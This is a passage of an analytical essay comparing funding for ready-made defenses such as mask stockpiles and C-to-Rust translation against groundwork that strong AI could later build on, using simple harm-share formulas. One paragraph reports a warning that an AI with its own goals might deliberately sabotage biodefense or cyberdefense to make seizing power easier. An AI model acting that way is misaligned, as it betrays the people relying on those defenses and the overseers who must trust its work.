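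A government can stockpile a vaccine only against a pathogen it already knows. Masks work against almost anything that spreads through the air, including unknown viruses, so they are the safer purchase for someone who expects AI to help people design new pathogens. But a stockpile needs upkeep and a plan for distribution. The United States used many of its N95 masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and had not fully replaced them when COVID-19 arrived.

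### How much of the harm comes before strong AI?

A simple comparison shows when protection now is worth more than preparation. Let *q* be the share of all future harm that comes before strong AI. A finished defense blocks a share *a* of the harm from the day people deploy it. Strong AI, once it arrives, blocks a share *b* if people have prepared for it and a smaller share *c* if they haven't. The comparison assumes that the two investments cost the same and that a funder can afford only one.

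Suppose first that *c* is at least as large as *a*, so that AI replaces the finished defense with something at least as good. A funder who buys the finished defense prevents *aq* of the harm before strong AI and *c*(1 − *q*) afterward. A funder who buys groundwork prevents nothing at first and *b*(1 − *q*) afterward. Groundwork is the better investment if

(*b* − *c*)(1 − *q*) > *aq*.

The left side is the extra harm AI prevents because of the groundwork, and the right side is the harm people suffer while they wait. The table uses the invented values *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5.

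| Share of harm before strong AI (*q*) | Harm prevented with the finished defense | Harm prevented with groundwork |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46% | 64% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 34% | 16% |

With these numbers, groundwork is the better investment when less than half of the harm comes before strong AI. If AI can do most of the groundwork itself, *c* is close to *b*, and the finished defense is better even when *q* is small. For example, with *c* = 0.75, groundwork is better only when *q* is below one seventh.

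Attacks that are already happening don't necessarily make *q* large. Suppose attacks cause $1 billion of damage a month for a year, then strong AI arrives and the damage rises to $10 billion a month for four years. Only about 2% of the total comes in the first year. The signatories of the open letter forecast a steep rise in attacks, which favors groundwork if most of the rise comes after defenders get much stronger AI, and finished defenses if most of it comes before. A single pandemic before strong AI arrives could also cause most of the total harm.

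The formula changes if AI without groundwork would do worse than the finished defense, which could easily happen with masks. Suppose a stockpile blocks 60% of the harm, while AI blocks 20% without groundwork and 80% with it. People would keep using the masks after strong AI arrived, so the stockpile would prevent 60% of the harm whatever *q* is. Groundwork would prevent 0.8(1 − *q*) of the harm, which exceeds 60% only if *q* is below one quarter.

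A finished defense can also add to the protection that AI provides later. In the first example, if the finished defense and the AI each stop their share of attacks independently, together they block 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 65% instead of 50%. Groundwork is then the better investment only if *q* is below one third. Translated libraries might add protection in this way, since software with fewer flaws still helps when an AI is watching the network for intruders.

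### Groundwork that nobody uses

Groundwork also depends on someone later applying AI to the problem. Fist, Burga and Hwang write in *Preparing for Launch* that "AI doesn't automatically solve the most important problems first". AI companies can earn more by selling ordinary products, or they can use their AI to build better AI. Cotra notes that society spends only a small part of its income on biodefense and cyberdefense, and AI will not necessarily change that.

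She makes a similar point about the companies' plans to use AI for AI safety. If those plans fail, she thinks the most likely reason is that the companies won't redirect enough AI labor to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign 100 of them to it. When 80,000 Hours interviewed her, companies had made no firm commitments about how much of their AI labor would go to safety, and she expected competition to push them toward using AI to stay ahead.

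Outsiders may not be able to buy the AI labor either. A company with a large lead might keep its best model to itself, or sell access at a very high price because computers serving customers aren't available to train a stronger model.

This risk favors the finished defense, which keeps working even if no AI labor arrives. In the first example with *q* at 20%, groundwork prevents 64% of the harm and the finished defense 46% if someone uses strong AI for the defense. If the chance of that is only 50%, groundwork prevents 32% on average. The finished defense prevents 38%, because it still blocks 30% of the harm without AI labor. Groundwork is better only if the chance is above 62.5%.

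Cotra thinks that at the start of a period of rapid AI progress, the leading companies will probably be within about a month of each other, and competition will push them to sell access to their models. She is much less sure about what happens later. A funder can prepare for high prices by owning shares in companies that profit from demand for AI, or by owning chips and renting them out until it needs them. But the funder would still need an agreement with an AI company to run the latest models on those chips.

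Companies have also begun to offer defenders special access. The signatories of the open letter want AI companies to provide their models, money and hands-on help, especially to operators of critical infrastructure. A week later, OpenAI announced a major commitment to supply them with tools in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. These efforts and Project Glasswing make cyber groundwork less likely to go unused. But they are voluntary, so a company could withdraw its help just when its computing power becomes most valuable.

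A funder can reduce the risk further by choosing groundwork that is compatible with any model. A utility that can't get the best model could then run an open-weight one on its own computers. But it might have to wait for an open-weight model that is capable enough, and attackers could download the same model the same day.

AI might also do the work badly on purpose. Cotra warns that an AI with its own goals could have a reason to sabotage biodefense or cyberdefense, since weaker defenses would make it easier to take power. Groundwork has an advantage here because a formal specification or a good set of tests lets people check the work of an AI they don't trust, though they have no equally simple way to check a pandemic response plan.

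### Could groundwork speed up dangerous AI?

Collecting training data and building benchmarks for defense may also help companies build dangerous AI sooner. Forethought discusses this worry in its appendices and doubts that one answer will satisfy everyone, because people disagree about how harmful faster AI progress would be.

For tools that have little to do with AI research, such as automated negotiation, Forethought expects the effect on AI progress to be very small. Building them could even slow progress, because although a successful negotiation tool might attract more investment to AI, the people who build it might otherwise have spent their time making AI stronger.

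The effect could be larger for a tool that automates research, because methods that work in one field may help automate others. Forethought would then weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against what the world loses by having less time for its other preparations. It adds that this balance may change, because the world will lose more by forgoing useful AI as AI does more of the important work.

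In the earlier example, the AI that screens DNA orders is due in month 22, and the dangerous virus-design AI is due in month 20. If a dataset brings the screening AI forward by three months and the virus-design AI by one week, the screening AI arrives first. Every other defense has one week less to be ready, which is probably acceptable. If the dataset brings both forward by three months, the screening AI still arrives two months after the virus-design AI, and every other defense has three months less.

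Sewage archives and lists of a water company's machines are unlikely to help anyone build a stronger general model, but tests of general ability might. Cotra's former employer, Open Philanthropy, awarded about $25 million for benchmarks of AI agents, and she urged applicants to make their tasks much harder and more realistic than existing ones. The benchmarks were meant to give early warning of what agents could do, but AI developers could also use such tasks as training targets. The benchmarks' owners can limit this by keeping the tasks secret and releasing only the scores, although developers would still learn from the scores which methods work.

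Some finished defenses can have the same side effect, though a stockpile of masks would not. The Great Refactor would produce up to 100 million lines of Rust, paired with the original C and C++ code and evidence that the two behave alike. That would be excellent training data for models that write code, including code for AI research.

### Projects that are both

A funder can sometimes get a finished defense and preparation for later ones from the same project. IFP presents the Great Refactor both as protection against memory errors and as a foundation for formal verification, which is easier in Rust because the compiler already guarantees much about how a program uses memory. In IDEAS, Arvinte and Cornelius similarly aim first for a correct and memory-safe translation, because people and AI can then understand and improve the code more easily.

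Galois and the university team that Barrett-Wilt describes both connect translation to proof more directly. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes one tool that translates C into Rust and another that formally checks whether the two versions behave the same, even in concurrent programs. Users get safer software as soon as they install the translation, and a later AI can use the checker whenever it rewrites the program.

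Regular sewage sequencing is another mixed project, since it can warn a city about measles this week and adds to the baseline that a later AI will need. Governments could similarly pay a factory to keep extra mask-making machines ready. The factory could start making masks within days of an outbreak, and AI might later find ways to run the machines faster.

Mixed projects usually do each job somewhat less well than specialized ones. Suppose a mixed project blocks 20% of the harm now and lets strong AI block 70% later, while the finished defense achieves 30% and 50%, and groundwork achieves 0% and 80%. The mixed project is then the best of the three when *q* is between one third and two thirds and second best outside that range, so it is attractive to a funder who has little idea what *q* is.

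These numbers apply only if both parts of the project succeed. Even a well-tested Rust translation protects nobody if maintainers reject it. The equivalence tests could still help the maintainers check an AI's repairs to the old C code, but only if the tests run on the C version and the maintainers have a copy of them. A project that aims to do both jobs should therefore publish its tests separately from the translation and start with libraries whose maintainers have already agreed to switch.
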